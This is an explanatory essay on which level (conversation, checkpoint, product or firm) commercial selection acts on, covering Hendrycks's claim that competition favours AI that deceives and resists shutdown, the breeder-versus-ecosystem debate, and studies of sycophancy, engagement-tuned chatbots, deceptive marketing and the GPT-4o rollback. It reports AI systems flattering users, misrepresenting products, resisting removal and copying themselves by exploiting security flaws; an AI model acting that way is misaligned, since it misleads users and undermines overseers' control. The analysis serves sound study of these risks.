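# Conversations, Model Checkpoints, Products and Firms as Levels of Commercial Selection on AI

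## The four levels and how to tell which one the market selects

Commercial selection is the process by which the choices of users, buyers and developers determine which artificial intelligence (AI) systems are kept, copied and funded. A person who cancels one chatbot subscription and starts another acts as a selector, as does a laboratory that releases one trained version of a model and shelves the others. After many such choices, some kinds of AI system are common and others have disappeared. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the hazards of interacting AI systems, likens gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, to the growth of a single organism. It likens the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, who use, ban or copy whole models, to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and replicates.

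The comparison leaves open what corresponds to the organism in the AI market. Biologists call this the problem of the levels of selection, and have argued for decades over whether selection acts on genes, cells, organisms or groups. In the AI market, the candidates are single conversations, trained models, products built around models, and firms. Selection acts at a given level when differences between the things at that level themselves explain why some variants spread and others disappear. Forecasts depend on which level that is. If customers stay with a coding tool because its model reasons carefully, careful reasoning should spread. But if they stay because the tool opens quickly inside their editor, the model can become more or less careful without anyone leaving.

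### One request, four levels

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a payment form rejects valid card numbers. The assistant reads some files, proposes a change and runs the tests, and she accepts the change. An instance, which is one running copy of a model in one conversation or task, answered her. The instance ran from a checkpoint, which is a saved, fixed set of weights (the numbers learned in training) that may be released under a version name. She pays for a product, which combines one or more models with prompts, tools, memory, safeguards and an interface. A firm provides the product.

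| Level | What varies | What passes on | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The request, the files in view, chance in the wording | Traces only: a saved prompt, a stored note, a transcript added to training data | The user, who accepts, retries or gives up |
| Checkpoint | The weights, and so the behaviour | The weights file, and through further training the weights of its successors | Release teams, app developers, users with a menu of models |
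| Product | Prompts, tools, memory, safeguards, interface, choice of models | Code and prompts carried into the next version, features that rivals imitate | Users and company buyers |
| Firm | Prices, research methods, safety rules, reputation | Working routines and methods | Company buyers and investors |

The word "instance" can mean three different things. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on where in a language model a subject might be located, distinguishes the physical instance, a processor running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of hardware. Customers deal with the virtual instance. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use the word to mean a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Their population therefore measures computing capacity,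 and one large model in service counts as several instances.

Checkpoints pass on their features in two ways. An operator can copy the weights file exactly, for as many machines as are available to run it, or a developer can use an old checkpoint to make a new one. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) counts fine-tuning from a parent checkpoint, reuse of data and transfer of architecture as inheritance, and treats new data mixtures and training objectives as sources of variation. According to that paper, models that score well attract more usage and so gain more descendants. Successive checkpoints that one developer sells under one name, such as Claude Opus, form a model family. Lo and Zhao treat such a family as a lineage, a line of descent with inherited features, and each cycle of training and deployment as a generation of roughly three months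 to a year.

The four levels are not strictly nested. The same weights can answer questions in a coding assistant, a tutoring app and a bank's help desk on the same afternoon. One product can also use many models, with a router (a component that decides which model answers a given request) sending the easy requests to a cheap one. And a firm can sell both its own assistant and access to the model inside it. If our programmer leaves that assistant for a rival app running on the same checkpoint, the product loses a customer, the checkpoint loses nothing, and the firm trades a subscription for whatever the rival pays per request.

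A single conversation can span more than one model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, reports the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin's view that changing the model ends the virtual instance even if the user's conversation continues. The programmer may therefore see two instances as one thread. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, an online essay on AI safety, distinguishes shared weights, context, memory and training reward, and gives examples of AIs that share some of these but not others. Two processes may write to the same notebook despite having different weights, and identical weights don't guarantee any shared notes. Anyone who claims that "the same AI" won or lost customers therefore needs to specify the level.

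### Variation, heredity and differential success

The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the three standard conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population differ in their traits, different traits go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary and offers his own reformulations.

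Lewontin did not specify how features are inherited, so his conditions can apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its features. He also did not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Likewise, two coding assistants can both gain customers in a growing market while one of them loses market share.

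The heredity condition has a stricter and a looser form. Lewontin's 1970 version requires success to be inherited. His 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only that offspring resemble their parents. The two forms differ widely for AI, since a new checkpoint may behave much like its popular predecessor and still fail because rivals have improved. Conversations have the weakest claim to meeting either form. They vary, and users prefer some to others, but a closed conversation has no offspring unless somebody reuses part of it.

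Selection can happen at a level that meets the conditions, but meeting them does not show that it is happening there. Lewontin himself remarked that there were many theories of selection above and below the organism but almost no direct evidence for them.

The word "unit" is often used for both replicators and interactors, which play different roles in selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with the example of swift deer. They escape predators and leave more young, which tend to be swift as well. The genes are replicators, whose structure is passed on directly when they are copied. The deer is an interactor, the philosopher David Hull's term for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that the copying of its replicators depends on how it fares. In the coding assistant, the weights file and the system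 prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) are replicators. The working assistant is a plausible interactor, since the programmer judges the answer, the speed and the editor together.

A copy must resemble the original, and the original must have helped to produce it in a way that explains the resemblance. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) adopts this definition from Godfrey-Smith in arguing that firms are interactors and their routines are replicators. A weights file moved to a second server meets the definition, but two assistants with matching sidebars do not if their designers never saw each other's work.

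Asking which level the market selects means asking which entities are interactors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interaction occurs at a level only if there is a trait at that level whose relation to success does not reduce to interactions at lower levels.

### Selection of and selection for

A trait can spread without causing its own spread. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a sorting toy, which he discusses again in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), a reply to Jerry Fodor, a critic of Darwinism. The toy holds round red marbles and square marbles of other colours. A filter with round holes lets only the red marbles through, but it selects for shape, because a round green marble would also pass. Sober defines selection *for* a trait as occurring when having the trait causes better survival and reproduction than the alternatives present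 in the population, whereas selection *of* a trait requires only that its bearers have higher average fitness, whatever the cause.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced the same pattern with AI agents. They ran populations of twenty agents for 25 rounds of five-digit arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but each output token (the fragment of text developers bill by) cost one unit. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. No agent was told the payment rule or given any feedback.

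Over ten runs, the market that fined errors raised accuracy from 37% to 94%. The market that charged for tokens cut average output from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy, which it neither rewarded nor penalized, fell from 37% to 10%. Its surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was about as strong in a control condition that removed and copied agents at random. The token-charging market therefore selected for short answers, and wrong answers spread as a side effect. Accuracy in the control also drifted from 38% to 67% without any selection. That rise was not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to attribute every trend to selection. The setting also penalizes bad answers less than most markets do, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some domains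 nobody can check the output, or nobody does.

In that experiment, one trait of an agent spread because it came with another. The same thing can happen between levels. If programmers choose a product for its editor, usage of the model inside it also rises, so the market selects the model because of the editor. This can have lasting effects if the model's developer sees the rising usage and funds a successor from the same checkpoint, passing on habits that no customer chose.

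Selection at two levels can also act in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the organism, but any mould with only the abnormal kind dies. The two kinds persist together. Similarly, a style of answer that wins approval in single conversations could drive away the product's subscribers.

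### The swap test

One can separate the levels with a swap test, which means changing the model, the product or the firm while holding the other two fixed, to see which change gains or loses customers. For example, one could run two coding products, P and Q, on each of two models, A and B, and measure retention, the percentage of new customers still using the product after 90 days. No public data of this kind seems to exist, so the figures below are invented.

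Suppose the market offers only P running on A, which keeps 80% of its customers, and Q running on B, which keeps 48%. The gap is 32 points, and nothing in the two numbers tells us whether the product or the model produced it. The missing combinations do. They might come out like this:

| 90-day retention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Product P | 80% | 76% |
| Product Q | 52% | 48% |

The product matters more than the model here. Moving from product Q to product P adds 28 points with either model, while moving from model B to model A adds only 4 in either product.

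In this world, a model can also gain market share as a by-product of selection between products. If P starts on A and Q on B, with 1,000 customers each, 800 and 480 remain after 90 days, and A's share of customers rises from 50% to 62.5%. If the models are swapped, P keeps 760 customers on B and Q keeps 520 on A, so A's share falls to about 41%. A is slightly the better model in both cases, but its share depends mostly on which product uses it.

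The same 80% and 48% fit a different world equally well:

| 90-day retention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Product P | 80% | 52% |
| Product Q | 76% | 48% |

Now the model matters, because A adds 28 points in either product, while P adds 4 with either model. Q would keep nearly as many customers as P if its maker switched to A.

Both worlds are simple in that the two effects add up. They need not:

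| 90-day retention | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Product P | 80% | 50% |
| Product Q | 50% | 80% |

Models P and Q each keep 65% of customers on average, and so do products A and B. An analyst who looked only at these averages would conclude that customers care about neither the model nor the product, and one who saw only P on A and Q on B would find two equally good offers. But swapping the models lowers retention by 30 points. This could happen if each product's scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and working loop, suited one model but not the other. Only the combination of model and product matters here, and customers keep or drop the two together.

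The swap test also applies to firms and instances. If P's maker sold the product to another company, with code, model and price unchanged, and customers then left, they would be responding to the firm. For instances, the test compares different answers from one checkpoint inside one product. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a partial swap test. They held the model fixed and varied the prompt, so their experiment shows what prompts can do but not how much difference a second model would have made.

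Real markets rarely show clearly which level is being selected, because customers and models are not randomly assigned to products. Suppose professionals keep any coding tool about 80% of the time and hobbyists about 50%. If P sells mainly to professionals and Q to hobbyists, the results will look much like the first table even though the products are equally good. Models aren't randomly assigned either. P's maker probably chose A because A did well in P, and wrote its prompts around A, so a quick trial of B in P will understate how well B could do there.

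Random assignment would remove much of this, but it is easier for models than for products or firms. The maker of P can give half its new customers A and the other half B, but it cannot randomly assign people to buy a rival's product, let alone deal with another firm. Good evidence is therefore likely to accumulate about models first, but that would not show that customers care most about models.

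Even a perfect experiment would apply only to the variants it tested, because Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives present in the population. If the two models tested are nearly identical, the product will seem to determine retention, but adding a much stronger third model could reverse that result. Retention also measures only whether customers keep a system. Copying and funding, the other two parts of commercial selection, may depend on different choices by different people.

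## Whether choosing AI in a market counts as natural selection

A market in AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions at more than one level, but people who agree on this draw opposite conclusions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) concludes that competition between companies and militaries will favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown. His critics reply that such a market is more like dog breeding, where people decide which animals reproduce.

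### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, calls the favoured systems selfish in a technical sense. Selfish behaviour increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others, and requires no intention. An AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless can count as selfish even if it has no notion of what a human is. He argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures.

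Hendrycks begins with variation. He expects many AI agents, each adapted by its owner, because companies, armies and private users want different things. In his example, some companies instruct their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones instruct theirs not to get caught. These agents differ in their instructions and could all run on one checkpoint, so the population here consists of products. Hendrycks also mentions differences in planning ability and in world models (an agent's internal picture of how things work), which would lie mostly in the weights.

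Retention, his name for heredity, requires only that each version resemble the one before. A developer may modify an old version, or one agent may imitate another. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, he argues, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. In that case a laboratory's methods persist while the weights do not, and the lineage is one of firms' routines. Hendrycks defends this loose standard with the Price equation, a formula for how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

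Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each member of the population, w is the number of successors that member leaves, Δz is the difference in the trait between its successors and itself, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how much successors differ from their predecessors. Nothing in the formula refers to genes or exact copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) goes further than Hendrycks, using simulations meant to show that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

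Hendrycks bases his case for the remaining condition, differential fitness, largely on the market. Products in greater demand spread further, their suppliers keep improving them, and competitors imitate them. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely appearing useful. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and one so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient, and expects the entangled one to survive. He adds that an agent willing to break the law has more options than one that never will, and that developers who build restrained agents will lose ground to those who don't.

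By this point Hendrycks has moved between levels several times. His example of web browsers shows why it is hard to say what was selected. Internet Explorer lost its users, Google's Chrome spread, and Microsoft turned to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. This could count as a success for Chrome's code, which now runs in a rival's product, but it was also the end of one Microsoft product, which the company itself survived.

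The shifting matters because the three conditions must all hold for the same trait in the same population. Hendrycks accepts this in an appendix, where he restates the conditions for a single trait and requires that the trait itself help cause the differences in how much information individuals leave behind. Sober calls this selection *for* the trait.

Difficulty of removal plausibly meets the conditions for natural selection among products. Accounting assistants differ in how closely they are connected to a company's files, new versions keep those connections, and companies put off replacing an assistant when switching would be painful. The case is much weaker among model checkpoints, because a company would keep such an assistant even if its model had no tendency to resist shutdown. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers this kind of lock-in, but his most serious warnings concern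 agents that hide their aims from their overseers, and lock-in among products gives little reason to expect models to do that.

His historical evidence concerns another level of selection, among research methods. He traces a decline in safety properties from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and then to large language models. Opaque methods spread because they performed better and applied to more tasks, so their opacity may have been a by-product.

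### Domestication and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but object that these conditions are minimal. They use Darwinian spaces, a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions to separate textbook cases of natural selection from marginal ones. In textbook cases, offspring resemble their parents closely but not perfectly, small changes in design bring small changes in success, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Slime moulds are more marginal cases, as are empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

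Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from textbook cases of natural selection in three ways. Developers borrow from one another, especially when models are open, which tangles the lines of descent. They also redesign systems in large leaps, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small variations. Most important, people direct the process with some foresight. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose among the results for a purpose. Boudry and Friederich give more weight to the choosing, because a breeder who picks the parents gets the desired traits even if the variation is random.

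These points apply unevenly across the levels. Exact copies of a weights file have a clear line of descent, but selection has almost no variation among them to act on. Borrowing makes descent hard to trace mainly in products and research methods. A release team comparing two checkpoints probably uses the most foresight, and a user who presses "retry" for a better answer probably uses the least.

The main objection to Hendrycks is that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He starts from Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also satisfies, and reaches a conclusion that is plausible only for blind selection, where nobody picks the parents. Breeding can select against selfishness, since people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, and many breeds have become meek. Hendrycks discusses artificial selection in his appendix, but sets the distinction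 aside because he thinks people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development can be read as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich grant that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they insist that it is crucial to which traits result, and they seem right to me about that.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI systems so far fit that definition, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems for lethality. If AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision, Boudry and Friederich would expect the traits that Hendrycks fears.

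They argue that commercial competition need not undo domestication, and cite aviation, where airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety while regulators enforced standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has far more uses than an aircraft, which makes its failures harder to list in advance, and that its makers understand it less well than aircraft makers understand aircraft. Before modern genetics, breeders had a similarly limited understanding of their plants and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

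In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen treats consumers much like breeders of AI models. He writes that a model "reproduces" if he is happy with it, because he pays for it and buys the next generation. He contrasts this with women who prefer unfaithful men, a preference that may harm a woman but still spread her genes, because her sons may also father many children. Cowen finds nothing comparable in the choice of an AI model. He expects pressure towards usefulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and calls these pressures relatively benign, except when the buyers are militaries, which prize obedience and may want systems that kill.

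Cowen's consumer chooses a model, but the money goes to a firm, which decides what the next model inherits. That may be little more than the name. Sycophancy also fits poorly with his conclusion, because a flattering model can please its user and make money for its developer while giving bad advice. Consumer choice can therefore spread a harmful trait without any parallel to the unfaithful man's sons.

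### The exchange over breeders and ecosystems

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the three researchers and their main critic agree that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence.

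Boudry and Friederich count borrowing between lineages as a departure from Darwinian evolution, but Müller and colleagues see more danger in it. Bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* summarises the argument that a language model might similarly work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code and incorporate it. Borrowing can therefore speed up adaptation while blurring the lines of descent.

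In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers Müller and colleagues' objections to the domestication argument. One objection concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions on benchmarks. Müller and colleagues see such techniques as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents produce successors. He contrasts the system with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them.

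Another objection is that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not weaken human control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry points to chess computers, which far outplay grandmasters but have become no harder to control. This example gives his view limited support, because a chess program acts only on the board.

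The objection most relevant to levels is that selection acts at several stages. A firm may favour docility, but platforms further along may favour engagement or the evasion of filters, and adversaries may favour offensive capability. Müller and colleagues conclude that later selection can bring back traits that the firm removed. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers produce 100 variants of an assistant, 20 of them manipulative, and release teams approve half of the harmless variants and a tenth of the manipulative ones. That leaves 40 harmless variants and 2 manipulative ones, so under 5% are manipulative. If platforms then make ten copies of each manipulative variant and one of each harmless variant, a third of the copies in use will be manipulative, compared with a fifth of the original variants.

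Boudry accepts that this could happen but denies that it amounts to blind selection. He argues that people who breed AI systems for engagement are still breeders, just as tobacco companies that made cigarettes addictive were still designers. He also doesn't think breeding needs a central authority, since thousands of people with different aims shaped medieval crops and dog breeds, often unconsciously. He adds that such diversity makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. That holds if the selectors want different things, but platforms that all earn money from attention may select for the same traits without coordinating.

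Boudry also sent the journal a letter, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators have to judge increasingly complex systems by outward behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a failure occurs independently once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten, while ten million tasks in service will produce around 100 cases. A breeder cannot select against a difference that never shows up in the trial. But the failure gains no advantage by escaping notice, so the argument casts doubt on the reliability of breeding but does not show that breeding favours selfishness.

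The same reply cites experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues do not attribute these abilities to evolution, but they fear that such abilities could lead to an ecosystem in which nobody controls reproduction.

### Who controls the copying

*Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies machines that evolve physical robots by whether humans assist with selection and, separately, whether humans assist with reproduction. The same distinction is useful for commercial AI, because the customer who selects a system often cannot copy it.

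In a single conversation, the user decides whether to accept an answer, but the provider's software starts the next instance regardless of what happened in the last one. With a closed checkpoint, the developer controls the weights file and can withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and retrain them, and the developer cannot control their descendants. The maker of a product controls its code and prompts but cannot prevent rivals from imitating its visible features. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under centralized human control, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's report on their proposal. A developer could come close to that with closed weights, but it is too late to do so with weights that are already published.

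Many uncoordinated selectors are a breeder in one sense, because humans still do the copying and choosing. But they need not act like a single breeder who looks over the whole result and changes course. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, notes that domestication itself works partly through unintended effects of human propagation. Wrong answers spread in a similar way in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where the payment rule rewarded brevity. Boudry's comparison with crops is most convincing where the people choosing can see a trait and are themselves harmed if it is bad. This is true of a farmer whose crop turns out bitter, but a platform may profit from compulsive use while its users suffer the harm.

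Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the agentic system around a model as well as the model. That seems necessary, because a developer can tightly control a checkpoint while someone else's product uses it to write, test and launch new agents.

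Investors fund some AI firms and customers abandon others, but nobody selects the population of firms as a breeder selects dogs. Hendrycks's remark about people under competitive pressure applies best to firms. A release team may select carefully among checkpoints, but its firm's survival depends on sales. In aviation, passengers and regulators made carelessness expensive. Where buyers cannot detect carelessness in an AI firm and no regulator penalizes it, the firm can skip careful selection, save money and keep its customers.

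## How user approval selects conversations, and when the firm's reputation overrules it

Conversations don't reproduce, but when a user clicks the thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, the developer records the click. If enough users approve of the same kind of reply, a later version of the model may write more like it. Sycophancy can spread this way. In April 2025, it became so obvious in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

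### From a thumbs-up to the next version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the withdrawal, describes how the company updates the model in ChatGPT. Staff take a pre-trained model and train it on examples of good responses. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and can draw on users' clicks. Once staff have a promising candidate, they run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest keep the old one. They compare the two groups' ratings, usage and preferences between answers shown side by side.

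User approval is therefore both a target in training and evidence at release, which makes the release test a poor check on the training. If flattery scored well in training because users enjoy it, the users in the A/B test will probably enjoy it too.

A developer can also train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which such models often scored well-written sycophantic replies higher than more accurate ones that contradicted the user.

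Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose one in five of a chatbot's draft replies flatters the user, and the reward model scores flattering drafts slightly higher than equally good honest ones. If the software writes four drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, it sends a flattering reply whenever at least one of the four flatters. That happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), however small the difference in scores.

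### Chai's experiments with engagement

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, tried this method on its customers. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a chatbot with six billion weights, tiny by current standards. After the initial fine-tuning, they left its weights fixed. They trained small reward models on records of past conversations and used these to select one of four drafts of each reply.

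One reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry", and a third whether both would happen. Irvine and colleagues gave a chatbot with each reward model to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
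|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. Choosing replies that people did not want to replace barely lengthened conversations but had about twice the effect on retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so that difference is unlikely to be chance. Selecting for good conversations and selecting for returning customers can therefore favour different replies, even within one company's app.

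Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error, while models trained on what users did next lengthened them by far more.

Irvine and colleagues worked for or with the company, and their manuscript still has placeholders where some figures should be. They report only relative gains, so a 30% improvement could mean that retention rose from 10% to 13% or from 40% to 52%. They also did not measure which traits the reward models favoured, or whether the people who kept returning benefited from doing so.

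### Whether people prefer a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

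Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants measured the effects of sycophantic replies. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The model was set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to return to the model with similar questions. Across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

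Participants did not seem to recognise flattery, and often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that the same reply came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery swayed their judgement of the conflict just as much. This weakens Boudry's comparison with farmers, because farmers can taste when a crop is bitter.

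Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and left out a neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. The 13% is also a stated intention, recorded right after one interaction. Someone who learns a month later that following the advice ended a friendship might feel differently about the model.

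Together, Chai's experiments and these make it plausible that flattery keeps customers, but neither study shows it directly. Irvine and colleagues observed Chai's users returning but did not identify the trait that brought them back. Cheng and colleagues controlled how flattering the responses were, but they asked people whether they would return instead of observing whether they did.

### Tuning models to win an audience

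In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience's choices to retrain two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and El and Zou trained it on the one most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions. They then tested the models on new material, with instructions to stay truthful.

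The trained models usually beat the originals, though not by much. With the variant method, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's posts, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou looked for five kinds of bad behaviour in the two models, and nine of the ten averages rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell (from 7.8% to 5.5% with the variant method) even though the posts became more popular.

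The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is also a margin over an even split in head-to-head comparisons. For Llama, the variant method produced both a margin of 5.9 points and a rise in misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 products tested.

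Buyers' approval may not explain why Qwen's trained versions misrepresented products more often. They did so 40% to 57% more often than the original, yet beat it at selling by at most half a point. If false claims spread because buyers liked them, one would expect sales to rise too. Retraining itself may have made the model more prone to false claims. In Sober's terms, that would be selection *of* misrepresentation without selection *for* it. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the effect of retraining from that of buyers' choices, as the random control did in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

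The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with the variant method. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. That supports using simulated buyers to measure sales appeal, but it does not show that people were responding to the false claims. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description mentioned no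 such material. A customer could discover the error only after buying the case. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might reduce the problem by penalising fabrications.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

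Before release, the update's scores on standard evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Management gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff had decided that this was unacceptable, and late that night they changed the product's system prompt to limit the damage. Replacing the checkpoint took longer. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

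In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. The second promise is stronger because long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, and people who mistake flattery for honesty may stay satisfied for a long time.

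### What employees told reporters

OpenAI's accounts cover the tests and the withdrawal in detail but contain little about the commercial motives. The main source on those is a *New York Times* investigation. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises the newspaper's interviews with more than forty current and former employees. According to these interviews, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, but managers overruled them because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

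The two versions largely agree, since OpenAI also says that favourable test results outweighed the doubts of experienced staff. They differ on what the tests measured. OpenAI says users liked the model and lists "usage patterns" among several measures, whereas the newspaper's sources single out return visits. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI does not confirm this in either of its accounts of the withdrawal.

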